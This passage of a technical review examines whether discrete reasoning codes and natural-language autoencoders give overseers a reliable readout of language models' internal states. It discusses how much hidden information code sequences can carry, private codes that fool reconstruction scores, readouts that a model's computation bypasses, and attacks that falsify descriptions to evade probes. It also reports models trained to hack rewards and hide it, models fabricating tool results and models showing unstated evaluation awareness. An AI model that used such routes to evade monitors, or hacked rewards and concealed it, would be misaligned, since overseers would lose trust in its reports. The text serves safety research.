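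A language model then learns to use the codes in three stages. First, small connecting layers learn to translate between the codebook and the frozen model. Second, the model itself learns to generate the codes of a reference solution, followed by the answer. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and checks the reasoning. For this check, the decoder turns the generated codes into text, and a separate language model tries to solve the problem from the question and that text.

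That last reward only weakly encourages readable codes. The separate model also sees the question, so on easy problems it may get the right answer even from a poor translation. Removing the reward lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 63.3% to 59.6% in one model but made little difference on two easier sets.

Larger codebooks help only up to a point. With DLR, accuracy improved as the codebook grew from 2,500 to 10,000 entries, then stayed level up to 40,000. Ramji and colleagues tried 1 to 512 codes, and 64 worked best overall. Beyond these sizes, the models may leave many codes almost unused.

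### What codes cost compared with written reasoning

| Method and model | Task | Written reasoning | With codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Assorted, Llama 3.2 1B | Seven maths sets | 14.1%, 655 tokens | 17.8%, 518 tokens |
| Token Assorted, Llama 3.1 8B | Seven maths sets | 33.4%, 579 tokens | 37.9%, 514 tokens |
| Abstract Chain-of-Thought, Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 92.6%, 1,671 tokens | 90.8%, 144 tokens |
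| Abstract Chain-of-Thought, Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 51.5%, 1,382 tokens | 50.5%, 174 tokens |
| Abstract Chain-of-Thought, Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 25.6%, 9,343 tokens | 24.4%, 3,438 tokens |
| DLR, Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 83.1%, 120 tokens | 62.2%, 6.5 codes |
| DLR, Qwen3-VL-8B | MATH-500 | 69.4%, 311 tokens | 54.0%, 30 codes |

The lengths for DLR cover only the reasoning, while the others include the answer. Token Assorted saves few tokens because it keeps most of its reasoning in words. It is also the only one of the three that consistently beats written reasoning here. Abstract Chain-of-Thought comes within two points of written reasoning while using a tenth of the tokens on MATH-500. On AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, it won 60.8% of comparisons, against 58.4% for written reasoning.

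In the AIME result, the model uses 3,438 tokens. At most 128 of them can be codes, so more than 3,300 must be ordinary words in the answer. On the hardest problems, the model probably still does much of its reasoning in those words, which a person can read.

DLR loses far more accuracy but also compresses far more. The loss depends on the problem. With Qwen3-4B, DLR scored 97.8% on MultiArith, a set of simple problems, compared with 98.5% for written reasoning. On GSM-Hard, which puts large numbers into the GSM8K problems, it scored 19.3%, compared with 52.3% for written reasoning. The smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, did better on MATH-500 with codes (34.0%) than with written reasoning (29.2%).

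Chang and colleagues also report that DLR scores far higher than Coconut and CODI, but this comparison is doubtful. They list CODI at 13.3% on GSM8K with Llama 3.2 1B, while several other teams got more than 50% with the same method and model, though they probably trained on shorter solutions. DLR scores 43.4% with this model. Its codes may be easier to record than continuous thoughts, but it isn't established that they make a model more accurate.

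### A record that anyone can count

A sequence of codes is an exact record. Without interpreting the codes, an overseer can store the sequence in a few bytes, check whether two problems produced the same sequence, count how often each code appears, and search millions of responses for a rare code. To compare continuous thoughts, the overseer must first decide how much two of them can differ and still count as the same.

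A codebook also limits how much the model can pass on by choosing a code. With K codes, one choice carries at most log₂ K bits, and a sequence of m choices carries at most m × log₂ K:

| Method | Codes | Bits per choice | Choices per problem | Bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract Chain-of-Thought | 64 | 6 | At most 128 | At most 768 |
| Token Assorted | 1,024 | 10 | One per 16 replaced tokens | Varies |
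| DLR on GSM8K | 10,000 | 13.3 | 6.5 on average | About 86 |

These limits are far below the thousands of bits that a single hidden state can store, and per choice they are also below the 15.6 bits of a GPT-2 token. But the total across a sequence can still be large enough to hide something. At 2 bits per token, 768 bits could encode 384 tokens of text, which is several paragraphs, in a language that only the model can decode.

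The limit applies only if the model has to pick one entry. *Fast Thinking for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a codebook, with 512 entries, but gives the model weighted blends of them. Blends can vary continuously, so the information in each one is not capped at log₂ 512 = 9 bits. The paper's formula computes the blends without using the question, which would make them the same for every problem. However, its plots show blends that differ between problems, so the formula probably leaves something out.

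With this method, Qwen3-4B scored 25.0% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 20.7% when it answered without a separate reasoning phase. The version that reasons in writing scored 50.0%. Adding a small network that controls when the model switches to written reasoning raised the score to 50.5% and reduced the average length from 7,075 to 5,332 tokens. Most of the accuracy thus came from problems on which the model switched to written reasoning.

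### Wrong names, units and numbers

DLR offers the clearest test of whether a discrete record is also a readable one. Its codes start from written solutions, and its decoder, like SELR's, can't copy details from the question because it doesn't see it. Chang and colleagues publish several examples in which the model answered correctly:

| Question | Decoded reasoning | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Eliza's pay for 45 hours, with overtime | 40 × 10 = 400 and 5 × 12 = 60 | The worker is called Ethan |
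| Metres that James runs in a week | 3 × 60 = 180 and 180 × 3 = 540 | The unit is miles |
| Pizza slices for each of two people | 10 × 9 = 90 and 90 / 2 = 45 | The result is 45 people at a party |
| Tom's books after selling 4 and buying 38 | 5 − 4 = 1 and 1 + 38 = 39 | Tom becomes Sarah halfway through |
| Years until a lemon tree makes a profit | 90 × 1.5 = 135 and 135 × 12 | The calculation makes no sense |

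The numbers and operations are right in the first four cases. Eliza's case includes 40, 10, 5 and 12, and a decoder that hasn't seen the question would be unlikely to guess all of them. The codes evidently contain much of the calculation.

The decoder gets names wrong because the codes can't hold everything in the written solution. At 2 bits per token, a 120-token solution carries about 240 bits, while six or seven codes carry at most 86. The codes can leave out the worker's name because the model can read it in the question. The decoder can't see the question, so it fills in a typical name. Chang and colleagues call these errors inconsequential, which is true as far as the arithmetic is concerned.

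In other uses, such as deciding whom to pay or whose account to delete, the name may be the most important part of a model's reasoning. If the codes don't specify the name, they are the same whether the model had the right person in mind or had confused two people, so a decoded text that says "Ethan" doesn't show which happened.

The lemon tree example is more serious. The tree costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to maintain, and it grows 2,256,855 lemons a year that sell for $1.50 each. It pays for itself within the first year, so the model's answer of 1 is correct. But the decoded text multiplies the cost of the tree by the price of a lemon, which doesn't lead to 1. Chang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the decoder's reconstruction of large numbers. That may be right, but the codes themselves could also be wrong, and the model could be getting its answer directly from the question.

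Researchers could help separate these explanations by replacing individual codes and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer stays at 1 whatever the codes are, the model isn't using them. If it changes, researchers could try to work out what each code contributes, as they would with an unknown word.

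## What can a readable internal state guarantee?

Most training methods for readable states reduce a decoding loss, which measures how poorly a decoder recovers a text from a hidden state or latent thought. A low loss proves that the state contains information about the text, but it doesn't prove that the decoded words are true or that the model acts on them.

### The information bound

Let T be the text and Z the state. The text's entropy, H(T), is the average of −log₂ p(T), where p(T) is the probability of each text. It measures in bits how uncertain someone is about the text before seeing the state. An ideal reader of the state would still have an uncertainty of H(T|Z), the average of −log₂ p(T|Z). The information that the state holds about the text is the difference:

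I(T; Z) = H(T) − H(T|Z)

Nobody can calculate p(T|Z) for a real model, but a decoder supplies an estimate of it, q(T|Z). The decoder's average loss is

L = average of −log₂ q(T|Z)

Subtracting the ideal reader's uncertainty gives

L − H(T|Z) = average of log₂ [p(T|Z) / q(T|Z)]

The right-hand side is a KL divergence averaged over states, so it is never negative. (Since ln x never exceeds x − 1, the average of ln(q/p) is at most the average of q/p minus 1. The average of q/p is at most the sum of q over all texts, which is 1.) No decoder can therefore beat the ideal reader, and

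I(T; Z) ≥ H(T) − L

Suppose each text consists of five words drawn at random from a list of 256. Each word carries log₂ 256 = 8 bits, so the text carries 40 bits. If the decoder's average loss on new texts is 8 bits, the state holds at least 40 − 8 = 32 bits about the text. For example, the decoder might give the correct word a probability of 1 in four positions and 1/256 in the fifth. A better decoder might recover the fifth word from the same state, so a high loss doesn't prove that the state is missing anything.

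The calculation requires the entropy of the text, which is known exactly for random words but not for ordinary writing, where a language model's loss gives only an upper estimate. Suppose a baseline model's loss is 40 bits on texts whose true entropy is 30 bits, and the decoder's loss is 8 bits. Subtracting 8 from 40 gives 32 bits, which is more information than the texts contain. The bound guarantees only 30 − 8 = 22 bits.

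Decoder leakage weakens the guarantee further. If the decoder sees the question, the relevant entropy is only what remains given the question, which is close to zero for a step such as "10 × 3 = 30" in the crossword problem. Even if the decoder doesn't see the question, the bound can't show whether the model has done the multiplication, because the 10 and the 3 already determine the 30.

The bound also doesn't limit what else is in the state. A hidden state in GPT-2 Small can store up to 12,288 bits, and 32 bits are about 0.3% of that. Another message could take up some of the remaining space without changing the decoder's loss. The loss would also stay the same if every later layer ignored the text.

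### Descriptions that can rebuild a state

The bound needs a known text to compare with. Natural-language autoencoders don't, because they describe a hidden state in free English and check the description against the state itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from copies of the model they wanted to read:

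1. The *verbalizer* receives a hidden state in place of one token's embedding and writes a short description.
2. The *reconstructor*, a copy that ends at the layer the state came from, reads only the description and produces a vector.
3. Training adjusts both to reduce the squared distance between this vector and the original state. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller distance.

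On three Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the states. Always guessing the average state would explain none of it.

The inventors warn that nothing in this objective requires the description to be readable or related in meaning to the state. To keep it in English, they first train both parts on summaries written by Claude, then penalise the verbalizer for drifting from that style. Without the summaries, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The finished verbalizers still make many false claims about the text the model was reading, and the rate of false claims stays roughly flat throughout training.

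Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted single claims from the descriptions. Removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing false but related claims harmed it more than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstructor responds to how closely related a claim is, not to whether it is true. In their example, a state is described as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" because the model is deciding to soften bad news. The two words may be enough to find the right state. The reason, which is what an overseer cares about, could then be false without lowering the score.

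### An audit of 1,517 claims

Dingeto tested how much the score depends on specific claims, using a published autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. Its descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where mismatched descriptions and states score 0 and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then replaced one specific claim at a time with an alternative, and counted the claim as *grounded* if the score fell by more than 0.05. Only about 2% of the claims were detectably grounded, compared with 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at a threshold of 0.10.

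The true share is probably higher, because the reconstruction often misses single facts. In a control where the state certainly encoded a particular topic, the method detected that topic only 28% of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, the corrected share would still be under 10%.

The score seems to reflect the general subject. It fell only to 0.75 when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions, but masking the content words lowered it to 0.04. Probes also recovered the gist of a passage about three times as well as its specific facts, so many of those facts may be absent from the state.

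An ungrounded claim can still be true, so the audit doesn't show that 98% of the claims were false. But a high score is no reason to believe any particular claim. In a related experiment, about 75% of the claims in a randomly chosen description were false, and picking the best of five descriptions lowered this only to 69%.

When the verbalizer was rewarded for grounded claims, the reward rose but the independent audit showed no improvement, apparently because the verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had more success with a language model that judged each description against the text. Using the judge for a short final stage of training made the checkable claims considerably more accurate, but using it throughout made the descriptions vague. They also told the judge to ignore claims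 it couldn't check, including claims about the model's inner state, so the training didn't directly correct those claims.

### False words that carry true information

Dingeto found a stranger failure in small models trained on template stories, where every fact is known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer placed her at a market with a mirror, yet its description scored 0.94 for reconstruction. Replacing "mirror" with another object lowered the score, so the reconstruction depended on a false word.

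This can happen because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together. If the verbalizer always writes "mirror" for a compass and "compass" for a mirror, the reconstructor can learn the swap and rebuild every state perfectly, even though the descriptions are always wrong. Dingeto calls this a *private code*. Private codes appeared in all five runs of standard training.

To confirm that the codes were specific to the pair, Dingeto scored the same descriptions with a reconstructor that had not been trained on this verbalizer's output. The share of code-carrying claims that counted as grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded.

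There is less evidence of private codes in large autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or shuffling their parts had little effect on reconstruction. These tests are good at detecting codes hidden in the phrasing, but they can miss false content because rewording preserves it. For example, a paraphrase of "carrying a mirror" still mentions a mirror. An independently trained reconstructor is a better test for false content.

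No codes appeared when Dingeto first trained the story models with RECAP, which adds heads that keep chosen content readable. On the larger Pythia-160M, RECAP raised the share of true words in the verbalizer's descriptions from 6% to 44%. A newly trained probe could read the chosen content almost perfectly, so the descriptions still missed much of what was readable in the state.

### What a causal test must show

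Even an accurate description of an internal state may describe information the model doesn't use. Training for readability adds a loss that rewards the model for storing information but not for using it, so the model could learn to keep an extra copy of a fact that the decoder reads but later layers don't use.

To show that a model uses the readable content of its internal state, researchers have to change that content, leave the rest of the state alone, and observe the specific change in behaviour that the new content implies. They also have to compare the result with edits of the same size that change something else, because any large edit can alter an answer. The twin-question test for latent thoughts comes close to this standard, because researchers can predict from the inserted thought which wrong answer the model should give.

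Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a model's internal state by editing a written description of it. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its state at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse (and "habit" to "house"), reconstructed a state from each version of the description, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then rhymed with the new words about half the time.

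Another experiment gives better evidence, because the edit did not name the desired output. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led to more odd numbers than a random edit did. But the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model. Šekrst and Geld point out that the result shows a causal link, but not that the state is a belief about rewards. The state might represent the instructions, or a tendency towards one kind of output.

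The descriptions have been less useful for ordinary behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising responses and edited the prompts to find their causes. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30.

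They then asked another model to predict, from the transcript alone, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions did not improve when it had access to a natural-language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about hidden states. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. A single state at one position may not contain information about what would happen with a different prompt.

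### Computation that bypasses the readout

A readout can be accurate, and later layers can use the information it reports, but it can still miss the reason for an action. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so information outside the monitored directions also reaches later layers. For example, a customer-service model's state might contain two numbers, m and r. The monitor reads only m, which is 1 when the model plans to give a refund. Later layers follow m when r is 0, but they send the money to a different account when r is 5.

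Suppose r is 0 in every test. The monitor is then always right in those tests, and changing m always changes the action, so the readout passes both a truth test and a causal test. But if a rare prompt later sets r to 5, the monitor still shows a refund.

A model can also bypass a readout by computing at other token positions, which later layers reach through attention, or in layers above the monitored one. It can also use a property that the readout discards, as the looped models could with the length of their states.

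To check whether the readout leaves out anything that affects behaviour, researchers could replace the model's states at all monitored positions at once with versions rebuilt from the readout alone, then let the model continue. If its behaviour stays the same, the missing parts did not matter for those prompts.

The couplet experiment suggests this would be a hard test for current autoencoders. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the state at the line break with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Claude Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The plan may have been spread over several positions, or may have mattered more at another layer. On Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier researchers had found the plan, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse".

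Limiting the monitor to a few concepts doesn't solve this problem, because the model itself still computes with its whole hidden state. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), an encoder reduces each hidden state to 16 active concepts out of 32,768, and a decoder answers questions about the model from those concepts alone, so a person can trace every answer to a short list. When the model refused a harmful request and cited the user's safety, the decoder cited legal liability, and concepts related to liability were active.

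### Detecting bad reasoning in latent thoughts

An overseer may not need a translation if a probe can detect that something is wrong. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, tested this on latent thoughts, using a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters trained in the same stages as Coconut. The data came from 12,000 stories about social situations, each with a moral and an immoral chain of reasoning. Two marker tokens, T and O, determined which kind the model learned from:

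| Markers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Action in training | Moral actions in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
| T | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
| O | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
| T and O | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

When a prompt contains only the marker T, the model should reason immorally but act morally, so an overseer can't detect the immoral reasoning from the output. Ramjee trained a linear probe on each of six latent thoughts to distinguish prompts with both T and O from prompts with only O. Ramjee then tested whether the probes could distinguish prompts with only T from prompts with neither marker. The model nearly always acts morally on both of these kinds of prompt.

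| Latent thought | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.4% | 84.7% | 78.3% | 71.2% | 64.8% | 58.3% |

Guessing would give 50%. The paper's text gives this accuracy as above 88% for every thought, but that is true only of the conditions used for training. Ramjee suggests that the model plans something harmful in its early thoughts and suppresses it later, and that monitors should therefore concentrate on the early thoughts.

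A simpler explanation is that the probe only detects a trace of the marker T, which appears in one group of prompts but not the other in both comparisons. Such a probe would pass the test, and its accuracy would fall if the trace faded from one thought to the next. Ramjee designed the comparison so that the probe couldn't rely on O, but it could still rely on T. A useful control would be a model for which T is equally common but has no meaning.

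The experiment also doesn't show that the thoughts cause the immoral actions, because the model can attend directly to T in the prompt. Inserting the thoughts from a prompt with both markers into a run whose prompt contains only O would test this.

Even if the best detection rate is accurate, it is too low for routine monitoring. Suppose one response in 1,000 involves harmful reasoning, and the probe correctly classifies 89.4% of both harmful and harmless responses. In 100,000 responses, it would flag about 89 of the 100 harmful ones and almost 10,600 harmless ones. Ramjee also notes that the model is small, that its bad behaviour was planted, and that other kinds of latent reasoning may look different.

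### When someone falsifies the explanation

Dingeto used RECAP's 64 chosen words to test whether a probe can catch deliberate lies in a description. The attacker replaces a correctly reported word in the description with one that is absent from the passage. A random replacement lowers the reconstruction score by 0.173. The replacement that best preserves the score lowers it by only 0.022, so someone relying on the score would hardly notice the lie.

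The probe takes the hidden state as input instead of the description. Its AUC here is the probability that it scores a word that is present higher than the false word.

| How the attacker chooses the false word | AUC with RECAP | AUC without RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.993 | 0.729 |
| Closest in meaning | 0.971 | 0.635 |
| Best for the reconstruction score | 0.952 | 0.508 |
| With knowledge of the probe | 0.909 | 0.242 |

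The attacker could not alter the state in either model, yet without RECAP the probe fell to chance against the lie that best preserved the score. A monitor therefore needs a state that the attacker can't alter and that contains the relevant fact in a form the monitor can read. Using words without a RECAP head again brought no improvement, with an AUC of 0.546 against the same attack, compared with 0.585 without RECAP.

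This attack targeted only the text, and Dingeto did not test a model that had learned to deceive the probe. Optimising a model against its monitor can make the readout misleading, because training may change what the monitor sees without changing what the model does.

### What an incomplete readout can still catch

Even a readout that is incomplete, or not usually right, can lead someone to a fault they can confirm by other means. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions of the hidden states repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and often before anything in the prompt suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples had translated prompts but untranslated responses. They later found such examples, so their diagnosis didn't depend on every description being accurate.

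Researchers can run a more systematic test by deliberately training a fault into a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on a model trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An automated auditor without access to the training data found this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder, and in less than 3% with other tools.

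Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which the model made up a result without admitting that it had. Descriptions of the hidden states sometimes mentioned "mock license records" or fake results. Only about 1% of transcripts without fabrication triggered a false alarm, but the detection rate varied greatly between training runs.

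The descriptions can also contain something the model has learned not to write. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examined models that hint at a secret word but never write it. The word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions, even though the autoencoders had been trained only on the original models. Some of these appearances could be guesses from the hints, but even those would give an auditor the right word to investigate.

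Šekrst and Geld object that independent checks are easiest to find where they matter least. Researchers can look for faulty training data, but they have no record of a model's hidden goal to check against. The same difficulty arises with evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's internal states showed signs of this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 evaluations the model never mentioned it. Making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce the signs, but the same would happen if the internal state only registered that a prompt looked artificial. The objection is a good reason not to treat such a description as proof of what a model thinks, though the description can still give researchers something to investigate.

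### What would justify relying on one?

Šekrst and Geld propose that a check on a description should be independent of the verbalizer's training, that claims identifying a state should appear separately from claims about what it does, and that the evidence should be stronger where mistakes cost more. The required evidence also depends on what someone wants to conclude:

| Intended use | Evidence needed |
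|---|---|
| Choosing what to investigate | A record of leads that other methods confirmed |
| Accepting a statement about the state | Error rates for that kind of statement, measured by a separately trained reader |
| Explaining an action | Edits that change the action as the explanation predicts, including in unusual cases |
| Clearing a model because nothing looks wrong | A low miss rate on faults that the people doing the reading did not know about |

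Showing that a model has no hidden faults is the most demanding use of a readable internal state. If an auditor finds a planted motive in only 15% of attempts, a clean result means little. To be reasonably confident that the miss rate is below 1%, a developer would need to catch roughly 300 independent planted faults in a row, since a 1% miss rate would allow that only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The result would apply only to faults similar to the planted ones, and the developer would have to repeat the test after further training, because readable content can fade or move to other directions.
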